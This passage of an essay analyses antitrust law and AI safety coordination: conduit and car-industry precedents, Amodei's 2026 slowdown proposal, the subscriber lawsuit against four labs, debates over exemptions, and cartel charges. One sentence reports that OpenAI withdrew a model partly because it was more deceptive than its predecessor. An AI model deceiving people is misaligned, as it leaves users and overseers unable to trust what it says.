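A product standard is more likely to be upheld, though the Court is wary of those too. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, at a cost of more than $100,000. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390.

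Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued and won $3.8 million in damages, which were then tripled. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give Allied the legal protection that covers lobbying a government. The Court said that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate such agreements because good standards help customers, but they expect experts to decide on the merits, under procedures that stop companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

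A standard is therefore legally safest when it describes the product and leaves each company to decide how much to make, when to sell it and at what price. Requiring developers to seal the network before a hacking test clearly fits this description. A ban on training models above a certain size is much harder to describe as a product standard, even if the people who wrote it care just as much about safety.

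### When rivals agree to do less

Competition law can also protect safety, because companies sometimes agree to be less careful than they would be alone. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies shared research and patents under an arrangement they presented as cooperation on a public problem. According to the government, they had also agreed to introduce the equipment only on dates they all accepted. They told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing.

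In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The cars cleaned their exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. Using more of it removes more nitrogen oxides, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission's case did not depend on any car exceeding the legal limits. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the neck of the tank.

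The German agreement turned a legal minimum into a maximum. AI developers would do something similar if they agreed on a list of tests to run before each release and promised one another to run no others. Each could then truthfully say that its competitors did no more than it did, but only because they had all agreed not to. A shared standard needs to leave every member free to exceed it and to tell customers that it does.

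Antitrust enforcers sometimes target the wrong agreements. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they accepted California's proposal for stricter emission limits than the federal government was planning. It closed the investigation in 2020 without acting, but the case gave other companies a reason to hesitate before promising to do more than the law requires.

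### A pact made in public?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September 2026 that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposal that day.

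Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow down together, and argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

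*Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the subscribers cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is harsh on someone who asks whether a plan is legal, and if courts accepted it, careful companies would learn to avoid asking that question.

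The subscribers also cite Altman's answer to the essay as proof that the companies went ahead with the slowdown. Two days after the essay appeared, he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work to give people confidence in AI's safety. But a company can do much of that work, such as publishing test results or giving evaluators access, without agreeing anything with its competitors. The day after Altman's answer, OpenAI confirmed that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for weeks, but those talks were about a standards body.

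The main weakness of the case is that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to act. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in such cases have had to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. In the public exchange the subscribers rely on, the executives endorsed a direction but set no date or limit.

That could change if the companies began to take turns. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, it gave its own reasons, including that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its strongest new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic could lawfully decide to do this by itself. If it agreed to do so with OpenAI,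 the subscribers would have a much better case. Commitments that depend on what competitors do fall somewhere between the two, because a rival that acts on a published offer might seem to have accepted it.

Even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers because the potential damages are so large. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 each per month for a year. The damages would be $240 million, which the law would triple to $720 million, and the subscribers could collect the full amount from any one of the defendants.

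The lawsuit is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and send its part of the dispute to arbitration. In mid-November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate. Nobody had reported a ruling on the merits by early December.

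### Waiver, guidance or law?

Antitrust officials have mostly rejected the idea of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies already in the lead. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

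Amodei's essay discussed a narrow waiver for conversations, but the companies may have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were nearly as sceptical. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition, because they could then be asked to weigh every other social goal too. A third preferred direct regulation because the developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. The Chamber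 published the answers without names or a count, so they do not show how widely experts hold these views.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which used only models that were already public when they tested each other's models in 2025, and says antitrust concerns may discourage them from sharing unreleased ones. But companies have many other reasons to keep unreleased models from their closest rivals.

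Clearer guidance would help. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were still working on new ones in July 2026. Ordinary rules can fit this industry badly. For example, *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the International Center recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations, which the leading developers would probably exceed as soon as two or three of them worked together.

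More basically, guidance binds only the agency that issues it. The subscribers are private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped them from suing, although a judge might have found it persuasive. Only legislation can give companies firm protection. If a law sets the pace for everyone, companies also do not need to agree on one themselves. The subscribers accept that companies may ask for such a law, and in November Amodei asked for one that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

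### From incident reports to training limits

The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from facts about danger to decisions about products.

| What developers agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | Technical facts reveal little about business plans | Leave out prices, customers and release dates |
| Use common tests | Fairly low | Results can reveal what a rival is about to release | An outsider runs the tests and keeps each company's results apart |
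| Set conditions for release | Moderate to high | The conditions decide which products reach customers, and when | Open technical criteria, with each company choosing its own date |
| Limit training | High | It resembles an agreement to restrict output | A law that applies to everyone |

There is a good precedent for competitors sharing incident reports. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning from Anthropic that a supplier's test environment was open to the internet would easily fit that description.

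Common tests are also fairly safe, and the Mercatus Center lists coordination on standards and safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that often help competition. The danger is that companies' other sensitive information will be shared along with the results. For example, an evaluator that works inside two rival companies must not tell either of them when the other plans to release its next model.

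Release conditions are harder to classify. Holland & Knight describe a checkpoint that requires a model able to exploit software flaws by itself to pass certain alignment tests before its developer deploys it. This looks like a product standard, since any model that passes can go on sale. But if only models that use the members' own methods can pass, or if members also agree to wait for one another before releasing, the checkpoint becomes a way to control the market.

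Limits on training carry the greatest antitrust risk. Amodei has suggested that developers might coordinate on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to build AI, and OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability. Holland & Knight warn that if a court decided such an agreement was simply a restriction on output, a safety argument would probably not save it. They expect a court to take a far more favourable view of companies that fund safety research jointly but each set their own timetable.

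So a developer can fairly say that antitrust law makes a joint slowdown difficult, but it can't use the law to explain why it left its own test network open, failed to warn others of a fault it had found, or released a model it thought unready.

### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the big American laboratories of acting as a "cartel" and thinks they are using safety as a cover. He accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails. The Standard reports that he sees the dispute as being over "who writes them", who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. He would look to the public and governments for solutions, in consultation with industry. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation. But Trump had also rejected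 calls for government regulation, so his opposition did not bring the public rules Gomez wants any closer.

Gomez competes with the companies he is accusing, but others without that interest make similar arguments. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a case of raising rivals' costs. It argues that Anthropic, which already admits evaluators voluntarily, would gain an advantage if governments made its competitors do the same, as it asks. It also says Amodei plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", the alliance between those who want alcohol banned for moral reasons and those who profit from selling it illegally. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that such rules will crush new companies that cannot afford to comply.

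Safety rules with a high fixed cost do favour large developers. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one with $100 million. California and New York deal with this by applying their heavier duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same audit would cost at most 2% of revenue. This exempts smaller companies that can also train dangerous models, although a company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay to have it checked.

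The charge is much weaker for limits on capability, which restrain the leaders first. Companies below the limit can keep improving until they catch up, so Cohere might gain more from it than Anthropic would. Leaders could still benefit if they had already passed the limit, or if it also made it harder for newcomers to raise money.

Senator Bernie Sanders objects to the companies' plans for the opposite reason. He thinks the plans will do too little and that the companies' leaders cannot be trusted to keep voluntary pledges. "We need binding international safety rules," he told an AI safety event in Washington in September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in reply that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, as Hindustan Times reported. Altman argued that people are most frightened when they suspect some companies will not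 do the right thing, and that coordination would give the industry enough time to work safely.

Lehane's answer is reasonable as long as the industry keeps supporting the mandatory rules once it has its own standards. Sanders and Amodei also disagree less than they seem to, since Amodei's September essay called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down. But Lehane's answer does not address Gomez's objection about who writes the standards in the meantime. As aicentral points out, whoever sets a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor can release its model. The makers of steel conduit had to recruit 230 people to win their vote, but the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not need to recruit anyone if they held most of its votes.
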